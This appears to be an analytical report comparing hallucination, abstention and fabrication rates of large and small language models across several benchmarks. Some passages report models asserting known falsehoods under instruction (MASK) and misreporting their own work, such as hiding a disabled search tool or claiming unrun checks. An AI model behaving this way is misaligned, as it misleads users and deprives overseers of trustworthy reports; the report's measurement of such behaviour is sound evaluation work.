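The model that came closest to this on the original benchmark was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gave it the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%, for G9v3-3B, another small model. A billion parameters can hold few facts, so MiniCPM5-1B presumably declined almost every question, which would make it safe to ask but rarely useful.

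A test of whether a model knows its limits would have to show that the model declines questions it would get wrong and answers those it would get right. The hallucination rate measures only the first of these. The share of given answers that are correct comes closer to measuring the second, and Haiku 4.5 had no advantage over GPT-5 on that measure.

### The 2026 version of the benchmark

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 private questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was 0.6, so most scores hardly changed and a minority must have fallen considerably more.

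Old and new scores are therefore broadly comparable, though a gap of a few points between models tested on different versions means little. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the grading models behind its index, which raised scores slightly.

The table shows how 100 questions would divide for six models. The number of wrong answers is calculated from published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the number of right answers is also calculated. The last column leaves out partly correct answers, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

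| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |

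The GPT-5.5 figures come from The Decoder, which reported in spring 2026 that the model had the highest accuracy of any at the time. The figures for the last two models come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for version 1.1.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, 68%, and a net score of 46. The 22-point difference is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It did not get 32% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 22 divided by 32, or about 69%.

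Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, roughly the same number as Fable 5.1. Fable gave more than four times as many right answers, so, price aside, it is hard to think of a user whom Haiku's answers would serve better.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one of the ten questions that it had declined or got partly right. It would then have 69 right answers and the same 22 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, because the 22 wrong answers would be divided by 31 questions instead of 32. This may partly explain why the rate does not reliably fall as models get larger. The overall error rate is a better measure of how often a model will mislead its users.

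Google's latest models lead the leaderboard on both net score and hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Its net score is not in the top three, so its accuracy can be no higher than about 49%. Per 100 questions, Argon gives at least 19 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and at least 18 fewer wrong ones.

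A year earlier, Google's models had been among the most prone to guessing, with rates of 88%. The drop to 4% and 11% suggests that a developer can change this behaviour within about a year, so last year's findings about a developer may no longer hold.

### Current small models

On December 2, 2026, Artificial Analysis gave net scores for three recent small models. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B comes from OpenBMB, a Chinese lab that Tsinghua University's language-processing group helped found.

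| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | −6 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion | about 4 billion | −11 |

The smallest of the three has the best score and the one with the most parameters has the worst, so size again does not predict the result. All three give more wrong answers than right ones, so a model that refused every question would score zero and beat them. Jackson and colleagues saw that their scoring could in theory reward this strategy, but considered it rare in practice because every model in the original test attempted at least 42% of the questions. It may now be less rare, judging by MiniCPM5-1B.

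A score of −2 is still good for a model of this size. GPT-5 scored about −10 a year earlier, on a slightly easier set of questions. Artificial Analysis concludes that knowledge is a relative strength of MiniCPM5-15B, but the net score cannot show this. A model can get −2 with 30 right answers and 32 wrong ones, or with 5 right and 7 wrong if it declines everything else. Li found that small models' recall of rare facts has barely improved over time, so MiniCPM5-15B probably beats GPT-5's old score by declining more questions, not by knowing as much.

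These small models are much less reliable than the leading models when answering from memory. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about twelve right answers for each wrong one, while MiniCPM5-15B gives slightly less than one. To make up for that, small models would need to be much better at choosing when to abstain, and they would still leave most difficult questions unanswered.

### How far the results apply to professional work

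All the original questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the scores are a poor guide to how a model would handle, for example, Brazilian tax law in Portuguese. A small model could do worse there than its English score suggests, because it is least likely to retain facts that are rare in its training text.

GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all the original questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing could favour other models in the same family, and suggest using several models to write future questions. GPT-5 itself still got a negative net score, though any such advantage may have raised its accuracy.

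A firm can also run part of the test itself, because Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the original questions and a new sample for version 1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the new public sample differed from those on the private questions by only 0.2 points on average. The close match is unsurprising, because the company adjusted the sample to make the two agree, but it does make the sample a fair substitute for the full test.

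With 600 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. For a single field with 100 questions, the margin is about 10 points, which is too wide to separate most competing models. Jackson and colleagues also warn against using the public questions to compare models within one field. The sample is better suited to testing the same model under two prompts, once with the benchmark's instruction to admit ignorance and once with the firm's usual prompt. If the model gives far more wrong answers with the usual prompt, the published hallucination rate is too low for the way the firm uses the model.

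## Large and small models from the same developer

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were more closely related to a model's developer than to its size. Models from the same developer usually share much of their training data and methods, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly. The comparison is still imperfect, because developers release models of different sizes at different times and often train the smaller ones differently, for instance by distillation.

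### Results from 2021 to 2025

In the best-known early result, the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA* to prompt models to repeat common misconceptions. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help. In one model family, the version with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the one with 125 million.

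The models originally tested on TruthfulQA were trained only to predict text. The web is full of misconceptions, so the larger models, which predicted text better, repeated more of them. The scoring also favoured small models, because an evasive answer counted as truthful even if it was useless. On ordinary trivia questions, the larger models did better. TruthfulQA is a poor test of current models, because developers train them to avoid such errors and their training data probably includes the questions.

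Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, sorting answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models with more training to follow instructions got more answers right but avoided far fewer questions. Later models often gave plausible wrong answers to hard questions that early models would have avoided, and human checkers frequently missed the errors. Size and instruction training often increased together, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from size alone.

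In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The larger model, o3, answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%, which OpenAI attributed to small models' weaker knowledge of the world. The older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on only 16%. Both newer models hallucinated at least twice as often as o1 because they attempted more answers.

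Since then, some developers have released cheaper models that abstain much more often, as OpenAI did when it replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. A small model that doesn't know an answer may therefore decline to give one instead of giving a false one.

### Claude models

Anthropic's model tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Claude Mythos 5 has the same parameters as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic, so tests of Mythos 5 also measure the model underlying Fable 5.

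Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has the fullest comparison. The company ran AA-Omniscience itself. The table shows results per 100 questions. Some figures are calculated from published net scores and may be off by about half a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 35 | 16 | 58% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51 | 30 | 18 | 63% |
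| Opus 4.8 | 58 | 21 | 21 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5 | 47 | 27 | 27 | 64% |
| Mythos Preview | 72 | 22 | 7 | 77% |
| Mythos 5 | 73 | 21 | 6 | 78% |

Sonnet 5 gives about 27 fewer right answers than Mythos 5, with about 21 more abstentions and 6 more wrong answers. In Li's study of open-weight models, by contrast, most of the lost right answers became wrong ones. So a cheaper model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer correctly, if its training encourages this.

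Anthropic may not have fully intended this. It reports that its staff flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, and that this may have affected the results. Sonnet 5 had the lowest accuracy of the models in the comparison, slightly below the Sonnet model it replaced.

Mythos 5 gives fewer wrong answers in total than Sonnet 5, and a larger share of its answers are right. But a buyer who compared hallucination rates would again choose the cheaper model, because the rate is 50% for Sonnet 5 and 79% for Mythos 5, which rarely abstains on the few questions it cannot answer. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. Sonnet 5 is worth using unchecked on such questions only if a wrong answer does less than 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does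 good, while for Mythos 5 the limit is 3.5.

Updates to a model can matter more than its tier. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had about the same knowledge, and Sonnet gave about 5 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Between versions 4.6 and 4.8, Opus's wrong answers fell by 9 per 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, however, reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more, and that it surprisingly often gave a confident answer when it was unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar change in the top tier, where Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers.

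Figures from different cards should not be combined. Mythos 5 has a net score of 53 in the Sonnet 5 card, but slightly above Mythos 5.1's 57 in the later card. Anthropic used the benchmark's public questions for the later test. On its newer private set, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1, a score of only 46. The private questions may be harder, or some of the public ones may have entered the training data.

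### False statements that knowledge does not prevent

Models also make false statements for reasons other than ignorance. The MASK test first establishes what a model holds to be true, then checks whether it will contradict this under pressure from a user or from the operator's instructions. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, the cheapest of the three models compared here, did so on 3.1% of prompts, Opus 4.8 on 6.1% and Mythos 5 on 8.6%. However, the earlier Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of all, at 13.3%. The most expensive tier seems to have become worse in this respect with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, it was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions called for it, even though it had noted in its written reasoning that the claim was false.

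Models that work with files and software tools can also invent what a file or tool contained. Anthropic tests for this by having one model play the user in simulated tasks and another grade the transcripts. Sonnet 5 misrepresented its inputs less than Sonnet 4.6 did, and in a later round Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less than previous models. The absolute grades mean little because most of the scenarios test something else, but the comparisons suggest that the top tier is more reliable here, even though it is weaker on MASK.

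Anthropic publishes less about its cheaper models. The Mythos 5 card has separate tests for questions with a false premise and for requests with missing context, but the later Sonnet 5 card has neither. Haiku cannot have been part of the closed-book comparison, since the lowest accuracy in it was Sonnet 5's 47% and Haiku 4.5 had scored only 16% on the original benchmark. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 lists safeguards, autonomous work, welfare and weapons risks among its topics, but not factual recall.

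When Fable 5's safeguards detect a question about a sensitive topic in biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass it to an Opus model and notify the user. A biologist who pays for Fable, the top tier, may therefore get some answers from a model with less factual knowledge.

### OpenAI and Google

In OpenAI's latest family, GPT-6 Astra is the most capable model, Sol is a cheaper alternative, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The name Sol can be confusing, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the previous Sol as the flagship, whereas GPT-6 Sol is one tier below the top.

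OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI ran its new models on the same conversations and checked whether their replies contained any error and whether they repeated the reported one. All three GPT-6 models made substantially fewer errors than the GPT-5.6 models they were compared with.

The test is closer to everyday use than a quiz, but it has two drawbacks for someone choosing a tier. It doesn't count abstentions separately, so a model could improve by giving more accurate answers or by saying less. It also consists of conversations in which an earlier model is known to have failed. Any different model would tend to do better on those, even if it made just as many errors overall, so part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI picked the conversations. OpenAI warns that the error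 rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Two other OpenAI tests measure how often a model misreports its own work. One gives the model a task that needs a web search but disables the search tool, then checks whether the final reply mentions this. With reasoning set to maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it 77.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times that of GPT-6 Sol, which puts GPT-6 Sol at about 5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Luna.

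The other test counts misleading claims in coding tasks, such as that a check was run when it was not. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. In both tests Luna, the cheapest model, improved the least in relative terms, so the flagship's 1.6% may not apply to the whole family. The new Luna is not necessarily the worst model, since the old Luna may have started from a lower rate.

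The gap in knowledge between a developer's model tiers can change quickly. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that Google researchers released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% and the cheaper 2.5 Flash scored 28.1%. One generation later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% and 3 Flash scored 68.7%. Google published these scores with Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025.

Li found that small models of a given size have barely improved at recalling facts, so 3 Flash may well be much larger than 2.5 Flash, though Google publishes neither size. A single score also does not show how the models respond when they do not know an answer. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more cautious than 2.5 Flash.

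### Pairs of open-weight models

The sizes of open-weight models are known. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families on questions, half of which could not be answered. Some of these concerned things nobody knows, such as future events. Others came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents removed.

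The study's main error measure, the "FC rate" (for "false commitment"), is the share of unanswerable questions that a model is inclined to answer. It does not count wrong answers to answerable questions, so it is not an overall error rate or a hallucination rate as this report uses the term. The table also shows the opposite mistake, declining a question that has an answer.

| Model | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable question | Right decisions overall |
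|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38% | 31% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13% | 48% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 42% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 48% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 28% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 18% | 77% |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 35% | 24% | 71% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20% | 38% | 71% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25% | 32% | 71% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38% | 12% | 75% |

The larger model has the better result in the first column for four families, and for Qwen it is better by a factor of three. But the larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models also declined many more questions that they could have answered, so much of their apparent advantage comes from declining more questions in general. The larger Ministral model instead answered more questions of both kinds. Only the larger Gemma model did better on both measures.

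A fairer measure is how well a model's inclination to answer separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, whatever its threshold for answering. Given a random question of each kind, Qwen 4B is more inclined to answer the answerable one 73% of the time and Qwen 9B 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger model did better on this measure in all five families. Size seems to help a model tell the questions apart, while its training largely determines how sure it must be before it answers.

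This advantage is less certain for questions answered from memory. On the set without passages, the larger Qwen and Phi models separated the questions slightly worse than the smaller ones. Ministral's reversal comes entirely from questions with passages. On one such set, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 52% of the unanswerable questions and the 3-billion-parameter model answered 28%, while without passages both answered about 35%. Someone choosing a model could easily draw the wrong conclusion by relying on a test of recall for work such as reading contracts, or on a test with passages for work that depends on memory.

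### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the networks to find out why models answer questions they could have identified as unanswerable. Each layer of a network has components that move information between tokens and others that transform it, and each component adds its output to a running total. The final total determines how likely each possible next token is.

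The researchers read this total just before the model writes its first word. They compare the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear", with the most likely other token. If the other token scores higher, they classify the model as about to answer. This classification matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

Because the total is a sum, the gap between the two scores can be divided among the components. In one case, researchers asked Llama 3B whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. One component in layer 19 added 8.27 to the gap, which outweighed the many components that pushed towards abstaining, and the model answered yes. The benchmark classifies this as an open research question with no established answer, though many readers would find a "yes" harmless.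 Some of the other "errors" in the table are probably just as mild.

To find out which components affect a model's decision to answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues gave each likely candidate an adjustable valve. They trained the valves to make the model lean towards answering answerable questions and abstaining from the rest. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every valve and once with pressure to close them. The components that mattered were those whose valves resisted the pressure, about 5% of all components in a typical model.

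Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, its lean towards answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, then dropped sharply. When it failed to abstain, the lean kept growing until about 90%. This suggests that the network has information that a question has no answer, but that this information takes effect late and is often too weak to reverse the lean.

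When the researchers multiplied the output of the late components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable ones they declined rose from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

In another experiment, removing the early components switched 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3% the other way. If these components only pushed towards answering, removing them should have made models abstain more. They evidently also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the decision does not depend only on two groups of components with opposite effects.

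The researchers then trained a small separate program to read the components and decide whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. Most of the gain came on answerable questions, where needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. Judging by the accuracy figures, the program still allowed answers to about 25% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 30% before. It needs access to the model's internal workings, so customers who buy Haiku or Luna through an ordinary account cannot use it.

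### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

Many models let the buyer choose how much reasoning they do before answering, but setting a cheaper model to reason longer helps little with facts. In Li's study, the average gain from thinking mode was equivalent to having about 40% more parameters. A larger model probably gains a similar amount from longer reasoning, so if both models use it, the gap between them stays about the same.

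*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions. A model that has learned to work towards an answer may produce one even when the question doesn't give enough information. Nguyen and colleagues cite this and two other studies to support the view that neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

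More recent models depend less on the reasoning setting. OpenAI reports that the drop in factual errors from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 was particularly large at very low reasoning settings, for Sol and Luna as well as Astra. This matters most to buyers of cheap models, who often use low settings to save time and money. A larger simulated time budget also made little difference to how often Astra failed to disclose that its search tool was unavailable. The rate was 3.0% with a budget of four minutes and 2.5% with a budget of a year.

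## Answering from supplied documents: fabrication and summary tests

A cheaper model usually stores fewer facts, and longer reasoning does little to make up for that. Retrieval supplies the missing facts. Software searches a collection of documents, such as a firm's contracts or the web, and gives the model the most relevant text along with the user's question, so the model can answer from that text instead of from memory.

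### Why retrieval should help small models most

In a typical system, a program cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. Many systems also match keywords, which works better for names and case numbers. If the document is short enough, the user can skip the search and paste in the whole text.

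Retrieval should help most with facts a model hasn't already learned. Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, did better with passages from Wikipedia than GPT-3 did without them, even though GPT-3 was about 65 times larger. Most of the benefit came on obscure subjects. On about 10% of the questions, retrieval caused GPT-3 to get wrong an answer it had gotten right without it, usually because the search had returned a passage that didn't contain the answer.

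Large models can use retrieval too, so a buyer also needs to know whether a small model is as accurate as a large one when both are given the same text.

### When the text does not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2024) separated search failures from model failures. They call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. The large models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models, such as Google's Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even with sufficient text.

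A poor search result can be worse than none. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions when it had no text, and to 66% when it had text that did not contain the answer. The text seems to have made the model more likely to attempt an answer without helping it get the answer right. A firm that adds search to a small model therefore has to check that the search finds the right passages. Web search during long conversations brings further problems, which the next section covers.

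### A test made from invented records

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models invent answers about documents they have been given in full. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses.

Most tests of this kind start with existing documents and add questions. Roig's software starts with a database of made-up facts and inserts them into templates to produce readable documents, without using a language model. The database contains every fact in the documents, so a program can mark the answers without a person or another AI model. The software can also generate a fresh collection at any time, so models can't have seen the documents in training.

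Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to count, add or compare across several. The rest are traps. They ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the collection, or about a detail missing from a particular document, such as the renewal date of a lease. The correct response to a trap is that the documents do not contain the answer. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which a model invents an answer.

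Roig tested 35 open-weight models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, on document collections of 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 words). Models that could handle longer inputs were also tested on collections of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig ran the test eight times on each model at each of four settings. The study processed 172 billion tokens, but more than 99% were input because each question required processing the collection again, so the total reflects computing effort rather than the variety of the documents.

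### Fabrication rates in short collections

The table shows results at 32,000 tokens. Each fabrication rate is the lowest that the model achieved at any setting. The last two columns give the share of ordinary questions that the model answered correctly at the setting with the best overall accuracy.

| Model | Total parameters | Fabrication rate | Correct, one document | Correct, several documents |
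|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 355 billion | 1.19% | 98% | 96% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 106 billion | 3.37% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3 Next | 80 billion | 7.04% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025) | 4 billion | 25.30% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 26.51% | 95% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 39.98% | 67% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 49.50% | 90% | 73% |

Even the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to about 1.2% of the trap questions. Only seven of the 35 models had rates below 10%, and the median rate was about 25%.

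Finding facts and not inventing them are evidently separate skills. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding a fact in a single document, but Llama made up answers about 15 times as often when given trap questions, whose answers were not in the text. The two models would score about the same on a test without trap questions.

### Whether family matters more than size

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. Llama 3.1 405B is larger than GLM 4.5 but had a fabrication rate 22 times as high, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one. Roig infers that some developers specifically train their models not to invent answers.

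Comparisons between model versions of the same size support this explanation. DeepSeek V3 had a best-case rate of 26%, compared with 6% for its successor, V3.1, which has the same number of parameters. The original Qwen3 4B invented answers to 57% of the traps, and the July 2025 version did so for 25%. However, model family alone is a rough guide. Rates for Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%, and GLM 4.7 had a rate of 16% even though it is newer than GLM 4.5.

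Size still matters when choosing a small model. All seven models with rates below 10% have at least 80 billion total parameters, and none of the nine models with fewer than 10 billion had a rate below 25%. The smallest GLM model in the test has 106 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether a small model from the same developer would also avoid the traps.

Among the leaders, Qwen3 Next is the closest to a cheap model. Only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active, so it needs relatively little computing. Quantization, another way to save money, raised the fabrication rate only slightly here. Qwen3 235B had a rate of 23% with its parameters stored in 8 bits, compared with 20% for the standard version.

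### How the rates combine in ordinary work

Llama 3.1 8B fabricates less often than the 70B model, but it also misses many answers that are in the document. This matters because most questions people ask about a document presumably have an answer in it.

Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions, each about a single document, and ten of them have no answer in the text. Llama 8B invents answers to about four of those ten and fails on about 30 of the other 90. Llama 70B invents answers to about five and fails on about nine. In total, the larger model fails on about 14 questions and the smaller one on about 34. The smaller model would fail on fewer questions only if more than about 70% of them had no answer in the text. Some of its failures may be replies that it could not find the answer, which do less harm than false answers. Roig's accuracy scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of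 failure.

The July 2025 version of Qwen3 4B would fail on about 13 of the same 100 questions, slightly fewer than a Llama model that is a year older and more than 17 times its size. Its overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 55% for the original version. Reading a supplied text is a general skill, unlike recalling rare facts, so a newer small model can be much better at it than an older one.

Questions that span several documents remain much harder for most small models. Llama 8B answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 86% for Llama 405B. Someone who wants to know how many contracts contain a certain clause would probably do better to ask a small model about each contract separately and count the answers with ordinary software.

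### What happens as documents get longer

Longer collections made nearly every model worse. Among the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10 percentage points. GLM 4.5's best-case fabrication rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19%.

At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 remaining models had a fabrication rate below 10%. Qwen3 Next had the lowest, at 10.25%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at the shortest length to 14% at the middle one and 70% at the longest, even though it officially supports inputs of that size. A firm that tested it only on a 50-page report could not have predicted how it would handle a 300-page one.

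Qwen3 4B had the second-lowest fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens (26%), slightly lower than that of a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. But the 4B model's overall accuracy had fallen from 79% to 52%. Llama 3.1 8B also fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but it got more answers wrong overall. A falling fabrication rate may therefore mean only that a model has become less likely to give any specific answer, true or false.

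These results favour searching for a few relevant passages over pasting in a whole archive, even when the archive fits in the model's context window. But the search may miss the passage that matters, and the model then has to detect that it is missing, which is what trap questions test.

### The temperature setting

Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and many guides recommend this setting for factual work. Roig compared settings of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

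A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of them. Three of the four settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time by chance. The 53% is therefore, if anything, evidence in favour of zero, and Roig's conclusion that a setting of zero can increase hallucination for most models is doubtful. The choice matters little in any case, since the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst settings was about 2 percentage points at 32,000 tokens.

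A better argument against a temperature of zero is that, with long documents, a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself until it runs out of space. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at a temperature of zero and on 2% at 1.0. These failures waste time, but they are much easier to notice than an invented date. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise.

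### Vectara's summary test

Summarizing is a different kind of grounded task because the user asks no specific question and the model chooses what to include. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard of summaries since 2023.

Each model receives an article with instructions to summarize it using only the information in the text, without making inferences. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the original, and a model that cannot summarize the article should reply with a set sentence. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then compares each summary with its article and scores it between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

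Vectara's "hallucination rate" is the share of completed summaries that fail this check. It leaves out refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining the difficult articles. To make this visible, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate has the same name but measures something different.

The original test on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had 1,000 articles and eventually became too easy. By August 2025, the leading models had hallucination rates below 1%. Late that year, Vectara switched to more than 7,700 private articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as the reference manual for a computer chip. Rates rose sharply and were higher for long and complex articles than for short and simple ones.

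Small models did surprisingly well on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its generation, had the lowest hallucination rate when the test launched, at 3.3%. Google's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The two Gemini models come from different generations, so size may not explain the whole gap. But Gemini 3 Pro's record accuracy on AA-Omniscience did not carry over to its summaries.

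### Why a small model can write more faithful summaries

Summary length could account for much of the difference. HHEM passes or fails each summary as a whole, so every additional claim is another chance to fail. Suppose each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported. A summary with five claims then fails 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), and one with 15 claims fails 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). A model that writes longer summaries could therefore have nearly three times the hallucination rate of another, even if each of its claims is no more likely to be unsupported. Vectara lists the average length of each model's summaries, so buyers can check for this.

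Knowing more can also hurt a large model's score on a summary test. If an article refers to "the finance minister", a large model may add the minister's name from memory. Even if the name is correct, the summary should fail because the article does not give it. A small model that does not know the name cannot add it. Models trained to reason at length may also be more likely to draw conclusions, which the instructions forbid. Vectara's results are consistent with these explanations but do not test them.

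Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* used the original leaderboard to argue that a small model can have a low hallucination rate. Intel sells processors that can run small models, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the newer, harder test also supports it.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still write poor summaries. HHEM checks for unsupported claims but not for omissions, so a summary of an insurance policy could pass even if it left out the main exclusion. A model could also score well by copying a few sentences from the article. For a lawyer or doctor, an omission can be as harmful as a fabricated claim, and harder to notice without reading the original.

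The test also includes no questions about information missing from the text. A Granite 4 model from IBM was among the leaders on Vectara's new test, but the three Granite 4.0 models in Roig's study had best-case fabrication rates of 43%, 53% and 78%. A firm that chose Granite for its faithful summaries could be badly misled if it then used it to answer questions about contracts.

HHEM makes mistakes, and Vectara sells it as a product for checking AI output. Similar detectors have scored below 80% accuracy on some sets of difficult cases, so a gap of a point or two between models on the leaderboard means little.

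### Danish and Icelandic

Roig and Vectara's published examples both use English text. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models Wikipedia passages in four languages, with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported word or part of a word.

| Model | Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
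|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

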